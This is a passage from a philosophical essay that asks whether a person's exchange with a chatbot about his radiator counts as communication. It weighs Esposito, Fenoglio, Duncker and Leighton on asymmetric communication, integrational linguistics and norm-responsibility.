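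Elena Esposito extended the theory to algorithms, arguing that an algorithm can be a partner in communication without understanding or intending anything, as long as its output is neither fully predictable nor random to the person who receives it. Fenoglio's summary contrasts such systems with a lookup table, which can't surprise people in the same way. That is true of small tables, but Omar couldn't have predicted the replies of Block's huge table any better than a network's. If all that matters is how the output appears to the receiver, Block's machine can communicate too.

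For Luhmann and Esposito, then, the advice became full communication when Omar read it and took it as advice. If he had closed the page without reading it, no communication would have occurred.

Omar's follow-up question is harder for them to explain, because now he is the sender and the chatbot is the receiver. If communication needs a receiver who understands, and the chatbot doesn't, his question seems not to have been communication, even though the answer to it was. A defender could say that Omar completes this step too, by treating the answer as a sign that his question got through, but then he is doing the understanding for both sender and receiver.

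Fenoglio accepts that one side does all of this work and calls the result asymmetric communication. A chatbot's output circulates among people, who read it, respond to it and use it. But taking part fully, in the sense of Robert Brandom's game of giving and asking for reasons, also requires commitments that make a speaker answerable. Fenoglio places all of this on the human side because only the receiver enforces standards of correctness, only people are accountable, and an output has whatever standing people give it. If two programs exchange messages that no person ever reads or acts on, those messages may have effects, but they have no standing as communication.

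Emanuele Bottazzi Grifoni and Roberta Ferrario argue that talking to a language model is only an illusion of communication, because the model can't keep the subject of the conversation stable when someone contradicts it. Fenoglio agrees that people provide this stability, but concludes that the communication is lopsided rather than absent.

In Omar's case, the chatbot isn't in a position where anyone could hold it to its advice. If the advice floods the flat, Omar can complain to a company but can't make the chatbot pay. A better chatbot wouldn't be in such a position either, because, in Fenoglio's words, "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion". The position depends on the arrangements around the chatbot, so if those changed, an identical chatbot writing identical words could become a full participant. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine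 such a position.

This makes taking part in dialogue depend on formal standing, as marrying does, and it isn't clear that dialogue works that way. Courts in many American slave states refused to let enslaved people testify against white defendants, but enslaved people still took part in conversations, including with the people who denied them that standing. Fenoglio could reply that the people in these conversations held one another to account regardless of what the courts did. That seems right, but it suggests that taking part in dialogue depends on keeping track of claims and answering for them, and behaviour is at least evidence that someone does this.

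### Frost on the lawn

Duncker would not call Omar's exchange communication. The argument comes from integrational linguistics, a school founded by Roy Harris, which holds that people make signs on each occasion to fit their activities together, rather than using signs that already exist. Someone who sees frost on the lawn and turns off the outside tap has made a sign of the frost, but the lawn hasn't communicated with her. Duncker thinks a person using a chatbot is in much the same position. The chatbot shows communicative behaviour, but there is "only one communicating participant".

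Duncker's own case resembles Omar's. Someone takes an umbrella because a weather bot's message forecasts rain, because the forecast on the radio does, or because there are dark clouds outside the window. Only the radio forecast came from a person, but she acts the same way in all three cases, so acting on advice can't show that anyone gave it. Omar's follow-up is the part of his case that least resembles looking out of a window, because she can't ask the clouds whether the rain will stop by six.

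Duncker argues that a chatbot only matches strings of characters against a stock of prepared skills. In one exchange, a user asks the weather bot Poncho about the weekend, and the bot seems to treat "weekend" as the name of a place. When the user gives the location as Brooklyn and types "WEEKEND", the bot replies that it "dozed off for a second". Duncker's description was reasonable for such bots in 2020, but that part of the argument is now out of date, because a large language model has no fixed list of skills and would handle "weekend" easily. The rest of the argument depends on the claim that communication needs a participant with human physical and mental capacities. If that claim is right, no reply from Omar's chatbot could make up for its lack of a body and of a human way of making sense of its situation.

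Duncker also quotes Trevor Pateman, who thought it obvious that people use an adding machine to add and that the machine adds nothing. If he is right, even the simulated addition at the start was the shopkeeper's. But the shopkeeper has no reason to care who did the adding as long as the total is correct, and Omar may feel the same about his radiator.

Fenoglio and Duncker agree about most of what happened. Both say that Omar did the interpreting and that the chatbot meant nothing by its words. They disagree about whether to call the exchange communication. One way to avoid this dispute is to study human–machine communication as a subject of its own, as Gvoždiak proposes.

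### Whether the verdict depends on the framework

Leighton (2025), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, thinks much of the dispute is over what counts as speaking. The camps agree on most of what language models do, but each adds its own requirement, such as the intentions Grice described, a causal link to the world, or a function acquired through evolution. Whether a chatbot "really" speaks then depends on which requirement one adds. Leighton suggests asking in what sense a chatbot takes part in dialogue, and adding a requirement only when it helps to explain something.

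The remaining core abilities are responding suitably to what someone says, repairing misunderstandings, and correcting errors. In Leighton's example, a user asks what Paris is known for, gets an answer about the Eiffel Tower, and says, "I meant Paris, Texas." The model apologises and describes the Texan town. By this standard, Omar's chatbot took part in the conversation because it had these abilities, which anyone can observe.

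The core is less neutral than Leighton suggests, because it assumes that language is mainly for coordinating what people do and believe, which is itself a view about what matters in conversation. Cohen could accept every fact about the Paris exchange and still say that coordination without an intention behind it is what he meant by imitation.

Leighton thinks chatbots lack "norm-responsibility". A chatbot is sensitive to norms, since it adjusts when someone points out a mistake, but it doesn't recognise the mistake as its own or regard itself as bound by what it wrote. Leighton's evidence is that corrections may not outlast the conversation, and that a model may argue for opposite conclusions in two conversations without any pressure to reconcile them. Leighton thinks saved notes wouldn't be enough to change this, because a chatbot can retrieve a statement without taking responsibility for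 it.

Leighton presents this as a conceptual gap that better training won't close. But the conditions for closing it are partly behavioural. The system would have to identify its earlier reasoning as its own, let that reasoning constrain it later, and defend, revise or withdraw it when a conflict arose.

Omar could test some of this. Suppose the chatbot's first answer didn't warn him about the boiler pressure, and a month later he pastes that answer into a new chat and asks what is wrong with it. The chatbot may well spot the omission, but comment on it as it would on a stranger's work. A plumber looking at her own old message would say that she should have mentioned the pressure, and she would probably mention it to her next customer. If a chatbot reliably did both, Leighton would have to explain what it still lacked.
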